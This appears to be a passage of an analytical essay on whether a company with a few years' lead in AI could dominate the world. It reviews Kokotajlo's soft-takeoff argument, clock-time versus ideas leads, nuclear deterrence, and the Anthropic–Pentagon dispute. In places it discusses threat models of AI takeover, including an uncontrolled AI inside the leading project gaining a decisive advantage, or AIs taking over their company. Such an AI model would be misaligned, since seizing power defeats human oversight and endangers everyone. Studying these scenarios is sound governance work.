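# Could a company a few years ahead of the world dominate it? Leads, leaks, hardware and implementation lag

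## The question and the argument it comes from

For more than a decade, researchers in AI forecasting and governance have argued over whether one organisation with a lead in artificial intelligence could come to dominate the world. In the simplest case, a company's AI is three years ahead of anyone else's. Its rivals keep hiring, buying chips and releasing new models, and in three years they will have what the company has today, but by then the company will have advanced further. Three years separate the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, from the models of late 2025. The question is whether a lead of that size would let the company overpower every competitor and every government, or would only make it very rich.

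Such a company is one kind of *AI project*, a single organisation (a company, laboratory or state programme) that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of its day. A *decisive strategic advantage* is the ability to overpower everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once an AI has such an advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace led an online discussion of his chapter on the subject, and one participant summarised his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

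The advantage is an ability that its holder may never use. It also depends on the period. The entry *decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This is why people in this debate often imagine sending a present-day power back in time to face an earlier world, as a way to judge how much a lead is worth.

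The idea that a short lead might be enough is older than Bostrom's book. Carl Shulman (2011) imagined a state that gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI and uses it to start an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI greatly speeds up the development of new capabilities. Rivals only a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind. Shulman thought a lead of many generations was far more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a similar claim in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human minds in every field) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

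The belief now has enough adherents to have a name. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "dominance doctrine" and describes a winner that could neutralise its opponents' defences while losing little itself. But Shulman and Aschenbrenner had states in mind, and the leader at the end of the AI race that Amadori and colleagues describe is a superpower. Companies are a different sort of contender, and the argument that added them did so almost without comment.

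### Kokotajlo's four claims

World domination by a single project is most plausible if AI improves in a sudden leap. In Grace's discussion group, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped create the training method behind ChatGPT, agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. People who doubt the sudden leap often cite him in support of a *soft takeoff*, a continuous transition to very powerful AI that involves many projects and resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times faster. They say the frontrunner in a soft takeoff will always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and that those rivals can combine.

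The researcher and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He offered the essay as an argument from historical analogy, at best one argument among many. It rests on four claims.

Kokotajlo first argues that several times in the industrial era, the strongest nation could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. He makes "beaten" more precise by borrowing Elo ratings from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a game. Under the standard formula, a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point lead gives 10/11, or about 91 per cent. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the top nation's rating for its ability to make war was at least 400 points above that of the whole world three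 decades before. One of his cases is the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910. He also points to warships and aircraft that became helpless against their successors, to small advanced nations that conquered sprawling empires, and to the great powers of 1910, any one of which he thinks could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had stood aside.

The ratings are guesses, since none of these matches ever took place, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. But his remark about the great powers explains why nobody took over the world when the technology was, on his account, good enough. No nation ever got 30 years ahead. There were always a few near the front, and they kept one another in check.

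The second claim converts those 30 years into a figure for AI. If change runs k times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead shrinks to 30/k years, which is three years when k is 10 and 0.3 years (less than four months) when k is 100. This assumes that power comes from the amount of technological change separating two rivals, however little time that change took. In a 2021 follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo argued that for much of human history a 30-year lead was probably not enough to dominate the world, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was, so the necessary lead seems to shrink as progress quickens. That supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish that the lead shrinks in exact proportion, and Kokotajlo called this step a conjecture. In the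 discussion under the review, he said he had only guessed at the range of 0.3 to 3 years and would like to see data on whether the necessary lead really has fallen in step with the pace of new ideas.

Even if both claims are true, a project still has to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo had often heard the objection that it could do so only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answers with a small model in which projects discover innovations and either publish them or keep them secret, and each can use everything public plus whatever it has kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, while the leading project finds and keeps 12 and its nearest rival finds and keeps 10. After three years the leader can use 3,036 ideas and the rival 3,030. The leader is ahead of everyone and its lead is growing, although it produced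 little more than 1 per cent of the new ideas. Kokotajlo adds that the gap will widen much more quickly if projects with more ideas also find new ones faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The objection therefore fails logically, because a project can be in front without out-innovating the rest of the world. But we can't tell from the model alone how much advantage a lead of six ideas in three thousand would give.

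It also works only while the hoard stays private. The third and fourth claims are there to defend that condition.

A *leak* is any route by which a leader's private knowledge reaches others, whether theft, departing staff, publication, or copying from a product. Kokotajlo's third claim is that leaks and successful spying will not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because technology moves 10 to 100 times faster. His reason is that the people, companies, governments and internet involved will be much like today's. If a laboratory can keep a secret for three years now, it could keep one for about three years then, and those three years would hold as much change as 30 to 300 years of the industrial era. His one historical example is the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He acknowledged that he knew little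 about this and that AI might make spying easier or harder, and he asked for someone to study the question properly.

The fourth claim is about the pressure to sell products, which Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect to rise 10 to 100 times either. A project that needs revenue has to sell something, and rivals can take its products apart to learn its secrets. In 2019 he could point to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had never turned a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. A leading project might therefore keep its best work to itself for about five years, funded by investors, a parent company or a government. By 2021 he was listing the drawbacks of not selling as well as the benefits. A project that does not sell gives up income, and rivals that do sell may overtake it.

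Together, these claims suggest a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. Several of them receive enormous investments, or governments nationalise them. They stop publishing their research but keep reading what everyone else publishes. The leader starts about a year ahead of the second-best project, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months by halfway through the transition. Kokotajlo writes that a six-month lead at that point is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution.

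That last figure does not follow from his own multiplier. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the crucial 30 years only if change is at least 60 times as fast. His range is right if the pace has by then risen to between 30 and 300 times that of the Industrial Revolution. He may have meant this, since he describes things as moving very quickly at that point, but he does not say so. At the slow end of a soft takeoff, a six-month lead falls well short of what his first claim requires.

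Kokotajlo gave two answers to the objection that rivals could combine. He thought that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to form than trade blocs, because he took such research to depend on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would count as one more project, and could itself gain the advantage. This second answer keeps his thesis technically true but makes it less interesting, as he partly concedes, because hardly anyone would describe the entire world economy as a project that has taken over the world.

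Kokotajlo's overall estimate was "30%+". This is the probability that a single AI project, or a single AI, will at some point be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to, given that the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. It is not a forecast that anyone will take over the world. Kokotajlo did not expect a human group to do that, but he worried about an AI inside the leading project whose makers had failed to control its aims. He thought a project with a well-behaved AI might hold back and, for instance, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. The estimate covers government programmes as well as companies. He gives no calculation behind it.

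### A company in place of a country

The evidence for the first of the four claims concerns nations and their fleets, empires and wars, but the third and fourth claims are about laboratories that keep secrets and live on investors' money. Kokotajlo needs this change of subject because he has to explain why no industrial nation became supreme by hoarding its technology. As he recalls, Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out anyway. He explains that entire economies leak far more than AI projects do, which may well be true. But he then treats the contender as the size of a country when he estimates its strength and the size of a company when he estimates its secrecy.

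A commenter under the essay noticed the switch. The commenter agreed that secrets can be kept only within single projects, and that a project might well hold a lead of months or years. But the result would resemble an ordinary country containing one company from 30 years ahead, rather than a whole country 30 years ahead of the world. So in the fair version of the thought experiment, a company goes back 30 years, and the question is whether it could win a decisive strategic advantage for itself or for the country where it lands.

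The commenter then raised four considerations. A single company might bring only one military technology back to the past, which might or might not be enough to dominate the world, although AI has more uses than most technologies. If the company shared its technology with its country, there would be an *implementation lag*, the time between having a technology and using it widely enough to change the balance of power. Others could steal the technology during that time, though they would face lags of their own. A modern aircraft maker stranded in the past would lack its suppliers' materials and parts. Similarly, an AI company might be 30 years' worth of progress ahead in software but not in AI as a whole, if progress depends on hardware or some other *public input*, meaning something that rivals can obtain on similar terms. The last consideration favours the leader, because AI that improves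 itself might turn a three-year lead into a longer one.

The commenter nevertheless thought these points mattered little and concluded that Kokotajlo's claims still held, but gave little support for this. On hardware, the commenter tentatively guessed that chips were improving more slowly and software faster, so software would matter more in a fast-moving future. The commenter did not estimate how long the implementation lag would be or how it would compare with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. That comparison determines whether a company would still be ahead by the time it could use its technology. A company with a four-month lead might need a year to put its technology to work. The nations in Kokotajlo's examples did not face this problem, because a nation sent back in time would arrive with its ships already built.

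Others in the debate gave more weight to the difference between a country and a company. In 2014, Grace's group discussed whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. She wrote that this was plausible, but that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same. In reply to the 2019 essay, Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that a smaller entity such as a corporation could do it, which surprised Kokotajlo.

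In 2021 Kokotajlo recommended against including his essay in a retrospective of the forum's best posts from 2019. He still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. But he withdrew the claim that a leader has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years, which had connected those two points to his conclusion. He wrote that commenters had attacked this claim a good deal but that, as far as he could tell, none of them had found the mistake in it.

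## What a company would need in order to dominate the world

Whether a company could dominate the world depends on what counts as domination. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage does not specify whom the holder must be able to overpower, for how long, or with how much harm to itself. Three recent papers about a race for advanced AI between the United States and its rivals, mainly China, answer these questions differently.

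Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt Bostrom's wording and explain that whoever controls a sufficiently powerful AI could take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. They allow that this could be a company. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider only states, and write that a state with superintelligence would have a "decisive military advantage" over states without it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the most demanding definition, borrowed from a forthcoming paper by Coates, which requires that the holder of the advantage be able to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. None of the three papers tries to show that AI will produce such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume it will and argue that racing for it would still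 be self-defeating, while the other four authors doubt it.

### Hard cases for the definition

A company that could overpower everyone else still has the advantage under all of these definitions, even if it never tries. It may not know that it has the advantage, because the only conclusive test is to try, and even then, as Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, it could fail through bad luck. A commenter on his 2019 essay expected that in a soft takeoff, several AI systems would each be able to take over the world at different times, but would let the chance pass because they were unsure of it. An unused advantage also wears off as rivals improve. Amadori and colleagues describe how a company could prevent this by using threats or force to stop every other AI programme, but that would already be using the advantage.

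Other governments might act on the mere possibility of domination. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would never use such an advantage to threaten their survival, and they find two obstacles. First, once the balance of power has shifted, a penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial next to the gains from breaking the promise. Second, the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. A company would probably find it even harder to reassure others, since its board can dismiss the chief executive and its owners can sell.

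The same commenter thought two parties could have a decisive strategic advantage at once, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had arsenals capable of causing human extinction. Kokotajlo liked the point, but the example works against it. Each superpower could destroy the other but could not make it obey, because enough of the victim's weapons would have survived to destroy the attacker in return. Two parties can both have the advantage only if whoever strikes first would win. Nuclear powers have tried to avoid that situation. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the two superpowers favoured weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

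Even a company that could defeat every army in the world would also need to undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on a credible threat to retaliate. For Katzke and Futerman, a military advantage is decisive only if its holder can do this. They observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and yet be unwilling to risk one major American city to do it. Patell and Guest say the holder must reduce the damage it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level. If a nuclear power can launch 1,000 warheads, an attacker that destroys or intercepts 99 per cent of them will still be hit by ten. To bring the expected number below one, it must stop more than 99.9 per cent, using a system that it has never tried in a real nuclear war.

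People who expect AI to make this possible suggest several mechanisms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI-based intelligence gathering that finds warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines so that a first strike could destroy them, and autonomous weapons that attack the command systems leaders would use to order retaliation. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Patell and Guest answer that many demanding technical conditions would all have to hold, and that Coates thinks this unlikely. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "tall" advantage, which is overwhelming but limited to one important capability, from a "broad" one across many. A company with unrivalled cyberweapons would have a tall advantage, and it could dominate nuclear states only if those weapons reached every submarine.

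### Growing larger than everyone else

A company might dominate the world by outgrowing it, by defeating it in war, or by gaining control of a state. The main obstacle to outgrowing the world is the company's small starting size. Another commenter under the 2019 essay pointed out that Kokotajlo took his figure of 30 years from the largest countries, which were already not far from the size of the world, and applied it to projects that were tiny by comparison. A project spending $1 billion a year, roughly what DeepMind was then losing, amounted to about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 16.6 times (log₂ 100,000) to match the rest. Even if a technological lead explained the last three doublings, the other fourteen or so would still need an explanation. The commenter added that such advantages are commonplace and not very interesting when the holder is already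 nearly as large as the world, since all of humanity minus any one person could take over the world if it wanted to.

Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He had been thinking of a large country that grows quickly through AI, although he also meant his claim to cover corporations, and he agreed that a smaller contender would need a longer lead. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020, with 1.3 million people, could probably take over the world of 1920, a lead of 100 years, but he was less sure about the world of 1970, a lead of 50. On that guess, if AI progress is 10 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead is 5 to 10 years instead of three years. If it is 100 times as fast, the lead is 6 to 12 months instead of less than four months. AI companies have far fewer people than Estonia, so they might need an even longer lead.

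The number of doublings needed has fallen since 2019. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had passed $65 billion. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or about 1,850 times as much, so Anthropic would need about 11 doublings to match it (log₂(1,850) ≈ 10.9), compared with 17 for the billion-dollar project. This comparison overstates the company's share of world output, because revenue includes money that it passes on to suppliers of chips and electricity, whereas world output counts only the value that each firm adds. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue were value added, it would need 13 doublings.

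A company that completed them while the rest of the world stood still would account for half of the new total. A commenter under Kokotajlo's review proposed control of more than half of world GDP as an upper bound on what domination takes. A contender with that much could probably win by military force, without untested technologies of persuasion. This assumes that it could turn its money into weapons, but military power doesn't always match economic output. Russia produces about 2 per cent of world output and owns nearly half of the world's nuclear warheads. A company with half of the world's income and no army would still depend on states to enforce its contracts and protect its property.

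Even very large growth might not be enough for a company to dominate the world. One participant in the 2019 discussion imagined AI and chip companies growing fiftyfold relative to ordinary firms. That is between five and six doublings, about half the number Anthropic would need. As the participant suggested, this could well make one director of such a company more powerful than any director today, but it wouldn't make the company as powerful as the rest of the world combined. Christiano argued that a project with more computing power than all others combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and that it would then make more sense to talk about a coalition of states. Kokotajlo himself doubted that any company could take over the world by selling even very good products. He thought it would eventually attract too much attention, and others would nationalise,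 tax or copy it.

### Winning by force

A company that could win a war would not have to grow so large first. Christiano thought a major power might be able to do this but a corporation would not, and the nuclear condition suggests one reason. A state considering a first strike can choose to risk retaliation against its own cities, but a company would be risking the cities of its *host state*, the country whose law and force it is subject to. The host would have strong reason to stop it.

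Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its host government. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of private firms as an extension of American state power. One of their examples was AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. If rivals reason like this, a company that seems close to a decisive advantage endangers its host country even when that country's government is not involved in the project.

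Katzke and Futerman add another condition for a decisive military advantage: superintelligence must cause an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the improvement is gradual, other states can keep rough parity by developing their own systems, or interfere with the leader's project before it is finished. So if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state will not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo set out to rebut a similar view. He equates a short lead in AI with decades of industrial-era progress, which answers the parity objection if the lead lasts. It doesn't answer the interference objection, because his historical comparisons move a finished army from one period to another, so its opponents never had a chance to attack it while it was being built.

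Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbered levels of capability to show how large a lead a company might need. Dominating rivals whose AI is at level 15 may take an AI at level 30, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine that at some level N, an AI will dominate anyone whose AI is at level N − 1. Getting 15 levels ahead is much harder than reaching a level first. An intelligence explosion might open such a gap quickly. They reply that very fast development also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI, and then no human organisation has the advantage. Kokotajlo would not count this against his thesis, since he had always included an AI among the possible holders of a decisive lead. But it matters to the company's owners, because the fastest way to get that lead is also the one most likely to leave the AI, rather than them, in control.

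### Gaining control of a state

In his review, Kokotajlo described a corporation taking over the American government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States. He usually assumed that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company. He wrote that small entities commonly gain control of large ones, and he suspected that he and Christiano had been talking past each other.

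On Kokotajlo's account, the company only has to control a major power, not be one. This probably answers most of the objection that a company is too small, because it needs influence over only a few thousand officials and legislators and can leave the rest of the world economy alone. But the company must first capture its host country, and that country must then be able to dominate all the others, including nuclear powers.

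Kokotajlo's evidence that small groups can do such things is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Kokotajlo wrote that Cortés had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, yet ruled it three years later. He thought that 1/10,000 of Mexico's armed forces could have beaten the original band, so neither wealth nor military strength would have predicted the result. He considered Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru soon afterwards good evidence that Cortés had not simply been lucky. He warned that he had not looked up the numbers, and his population fraction is too small, though this hardly affects the argument. Estimates of central Mexico's population run from about 5 million to 25 million, so 500 men were between 1/10,000 and 1/50,000 of it.

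Historians raise more serious difficulties. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), and Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stress how much the Spaniards owed to the Aztecs' indigenous enemies. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, roughly a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other local states. Smallpox had already swept through the city and killed an emperor. Restall also argues that the conquest took much longer than a few years, since large areas held out for decades or more. Two famous successes are also a poor guide to the odds, because other expeditions failed. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528 survived.

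A small group may still be able to capture a large society, but this history suggests that it does so by exploiting divisions and finding allies far more numerous than itself, which a company could also attempt. What happened afterwards fits the comparison less well. Cortés conquered Mexico for the Spanish Crown, which soon sent judges to govern it in his place and, in 1535, a viceroy. In Peru, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled against the Crown, and royal forces executed him in 1548. The conquistadors lost political control to their own host state even though it was an ocean away, whereas an AI company and its data centres are within reach of the host's police from the start. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, also compare the owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors, but they have in mind a nation, which has no host state to answer to.

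Katzke and Futerman give a better reason to take this route seriously. An AI that lets a state dominate other states would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could contain. They make this argument about a national project run quickly and in secret, but it applies equally to the executives of a company that such a project depends on.

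### How others would respond

A company on any of these routes would face people who want to stop it. Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition of rivals could do so by research alone. It would have to keep the leader from using the coalition's discoveries, which means keeping secrets across a large part of the world, while the leader has to keep them only inside one organisation. He thought that a coalition with enough political power to enforce such an embargo might as well annex the leader or shut it down. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could defeat the strongest if they united but seldom do, and he expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. Christiano thought the coalition would not need to be tightly run. He expected it to look much like today's world economy, whose members already gain access to one another's private innovations through trade. But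 Kokotajlo's remark about annexation may weaken his own thesis more than Christiano's argument does, because governments that can close a company do not have to out-research it.

Kokotajlo pointed out that a government could also tax an entire AI-driven economy and spend the proceeds on its own secret project, whose funding would grow with the industry. This would hold the company back and create a more plausible contender for world domination. Nationalisation would do the same more directly, by transferring the company's lead to a state.

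Foreign governments can neither tax nor nationalise an American company, so they might turn to sabotage. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finished its work, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. They doubt that secrecy would protect the project, because it would have to be so large. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the threat a standing deterrent, so that states refrain from building superintelligence because they expect others to disable the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a strike could halt work at a data centre almost at once. But it would not stop progress in algorithms and hardware elsewhere, and even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with large effects. If cyberattacks failed, rivals would have only missiles left, and using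 them could lead to nuclear escalation. Sabotage could therefore delay a leader, but rivals would accept the risk only if they believed domination was close.

### What governments have done so far

The record of 2025 and 2026 is much milder. Patell and Guest mention that the US Department of Defense engaged Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. In June 2026, President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The next month, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading company give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of its equity.

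The government stakes in AI companies that Trump is considering would fall far short of nationalisation. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, his model is a 2025 deal in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and got no board seat. A shareholder on those terms profits from a company's lead but has little say in how the company uses it. CoinGape also reports that leading technology companies signed an agreement with Trump at the end of September on internal controls and outside audits, but the agreement is voluntary.

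The best documented case of a government penalising a leading AI company is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that the company was a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The government relied on two statutes, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designation allowed the government to bar its contractors and suppliers from using Anthropic's products.

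Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national-security work. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could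 manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

That reasoning bears on Kokotajlo's third route. A company that supplies a government with AI and keeps the power to change it has leverage over that government, and the court let the Pentagon act on that risk without proof of malice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could let the government use a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic firms whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

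The penalty is modest. Other parts of the federal government may still buy from Anthropic, ETV Bharat reports. The Reuters revenue figure dates from the end of July, nearly five months after the formal designation, so losing the Pentagon's business had not kept the company from becoming very large. The Pentagon also gives something up. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, as a sign of what it could lose by excluding the company.

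The dispute was still open in late November. On 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration had asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

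## What being years ahead means

Kokotajlo withdrew his argument because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The two rise and fall together only while the pace of progress stays the same. A *clock-time lead* is how long the follower will need to reach the point where the leader is now. An *ideas lead* is how many more useful ideas the leader can draw on than the follower. If one project has hoarded 100 ideas and its rival 10, and both can use everything public, the first is 90 ideas ahead. How many months the rival needs to close that gap depends on how fast it gains ideas.

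To know how much stronger the leader is, we also need the *capability ratio*, the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. A cement maker three years behind the best in its industry sells almost the same cement, but in a field where the best products double in capability every year, a company three years behind has products one-eighth as capable. If capability doubles every d years, a clock-time lead of T years gives a ratio of 2^(T/d).

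This formula explains Kokotajlo's second claim, that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose military capability doubled every 20 years in the industrial era. A nation 30 years ahead would then have been about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as capable as its rivals. If everything now moves ten times faster, capability doubles every two years, and a three-year lead gives the same advantage. Kokotajlo's error was his later argument that a company with a three-year lead at the start of the acceleration had a reasonable chance of keeping it.

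### Two cars and the wind

In Kokotajlo's toy model, projects publish or hoard their ideas. The 2021 version adds the assumption that a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. Other projects may also rediscover a hoarded idea.

Suppose nobody publishes anything, the leader has 200 ideas and the follower 100, and each doubles its stock every year. The follower is then one year behind. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind and the leader still has twice as many ideas. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

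Real projects do not keep all their discoveries secret, so Kokotajlo supposes that the leading project finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public discoveries that every project can use. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the lead car's acceleration. The lead car gains only a little distance, and both cars are soon going so fast that the second one covers the gap in far less than three seconds.

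The same thing happens with ideas. Suppose a follower gains 10 ideas a year, nine of them public and one its own, and the leader has hoarded 30 ideas that the follower lacks. The follower needs three years to gain that many, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 100 ideas a year and the lead shrinks to 0.3 years, or less than four months, even though nobody has stolen any of the leader's 30 ideas.

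| | Old pace | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains in a year | 10 | 100 |
| Clock-time lead from 30 hoarded ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Clock-time lead needed for domination | 30 years | 3 years |
| Ideas lead needed for domination | 300 | 300 |

Kokotajlo had assumed that the necessary lead would shrink from 30 years to three while the actual lead stayed at three. If the acceleration shrinks both leads tenfold, the leader still has only a tenth of the ideas it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would have to increase its hoard from 30 ideas to 300. Kokotajlo calls this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century, which in this example would also take 270 extra ideas.

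Kokotajlo had already listed several things that might help a leader pull away. The best-known project finds it easier to attract talent and investment, large companies often lobby for regulations that slow their competitors, and a product with more users may bring in more data. After the correction, he thought these advantages would have to be "very strong indeed" to make up for the automatic shrinking of the lead.

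### How much of the world's progress one company would have to make

A decisive advantage depends on how much of all progress a single project makes and keeps to itself, and speed alone neither creates nor removes one. Suppose that after the acceleration the world finds 100 ideas a year. One company finds 10 of them and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes the other 90. The company's lead in ideas grows by 10 a year and reaches 300 after 30 years. If the company makes 30 per cent of the discoveries instead, its lead reaches 300 in ten years. Another tenfold acceleration would cut these times to three years and one year, but the world would still have to make the same total number of discoveries: 3,000 if the company's share is 10 per cent, and 1,000 if it is 30 per cent.

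Kokotajlo also settled on 30 per cent, although he gave no calculation. He wrote that even a takeoff lasting several years might be uneven, and that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In the example, the industrial-era world found 10 ideas a year, so 1,000 ideas amount to a century of progress at that pace. His guess is therefore about right if the takeoff produces a century's worth of progress in a few years and the company keeps all its secrets. If the takeoff produces only 30 years' worth, a company with a 30 per cent share would end up 90 ideas ahead, less than a third of what it needs. The company's share might also rise during the takeoff if AI speeds up its research more than research elsewhere.

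A large share of new ideas would not help a company much against a rival that had one too. If two companies each find and keep secret 30 ideas a year and the rest of the world publishes 40, both companies gain 70 a year and neither pulls ahead. Everyone else gains only 40, so the two companies might become dominant but hold each other in check, much as the great powers did in Kokotajlo's account of the industrial era. The 30 per cent figure makes most sense if the remaining 70 per cent is public or scattered among many small projects.

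This arithmetic treats a 300-idea lead as equally useful at any time, which may be wrong. If the follower can use 600 ideas, a leader with 300 more has 1.5 times as many. Once public research has raised the follower's stock to 6,000, the same lead gives the leader only 1.05 times as many. If power depends on the ratio, many new public discoveries would weaken the leader even if its lead stayed at 300 ideas. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate should depend on ideas rather than clock time. He replied "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky" and said there was probably a better one that tied the advantage to the ideas lead.

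Another reader thought the correction did little damage to the argument, because it changed the time margins without showing that a soft takeoff couldn't produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that such an advantage was still possible, but he thought his main argument now supported something close to the opposite conclusion, because shrinking leads make a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He was also puzzled that the corrected model seemed to conflict with his reading of history, in which sudden takeovers and upsets in the balance of power have happened many times.

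Kokotajlo partly returned to his earlier view after a commenter raised his original point that leaks will speed up less than technology does, which would let a leader hoard more ideas than leaders could in the past. He was now unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking, but he still predicted that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods.

### Whether a company can afford to hoard

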